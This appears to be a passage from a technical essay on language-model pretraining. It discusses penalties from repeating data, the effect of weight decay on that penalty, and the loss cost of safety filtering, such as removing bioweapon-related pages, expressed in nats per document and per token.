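Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the score lost to ten passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, offer an explanation. They trained networks with up to a billion parameters on repeated FineWeb text and found that repetition adds a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

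P × (number of repeats) × (parameters / unique tokens)

P is a fitted constant. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, ten passes mean nine repeats and 0.5 parameters per unique token, giving a product of 4.5. For two passes the product is 0.1, so the predicted penalty is 45 times as large for ten passes as for two. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its standard value reduced P by about 70% but raised the loss for text seen only once.

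Filtered text does not seem to tolerate more repetition. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, overfitting began after a similar number of passes. Fang and colleagues also saw no sign that better corpora can be repeated more. They found that training on DCLM-Baseline could do worse than a single pass over the larger corpus if DCLM-Baseline had too few unique tokens for the size of the network. They expect a couple of passes over the larger corpus to beat many passes over the smaller one when data is much scarcer than compute.

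### Removing a small share of documents

Developers can also filter for safety, for example by removing pages that would help someone make a biological weapon. Such a filter may reject only a small part of the pool. If it removes 8% of documents, Z is 0.92 and the ceiling is −ln 0.92, or 0.083 nats per document. At DCLM-Baseline's average length, this is 0.00007 nats per token, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the compute for a 7B-1x run.

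The effect on the removed subject can be much larger. If the rejected pages are of average length, a network trained on 138 billion unfiltered tokens gets about 11 billion of them from those pages. In the filtered corpus, the only pages on the subject are those the filter missed, so a network trained on it has to infer the rest from related material. How much it can infer depends on the subject and on how many of these pages remain.

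A model trained on filtered text has no upper limit on its loss on the rejected pages. The FineWeb-Edu network has an extra loss of 0.23 nats per token on ordinary Common Crawl text, which gives an idea of the possible size, although the educational filter removes far more than 8%.

The ceiling also depends on which side of the filter becomes the training corpus. If a developer kept only the 8%, the ceiling would be 2.53 nats per document, about 30 times as high, although the boundary between the two groups of pages would be the same.
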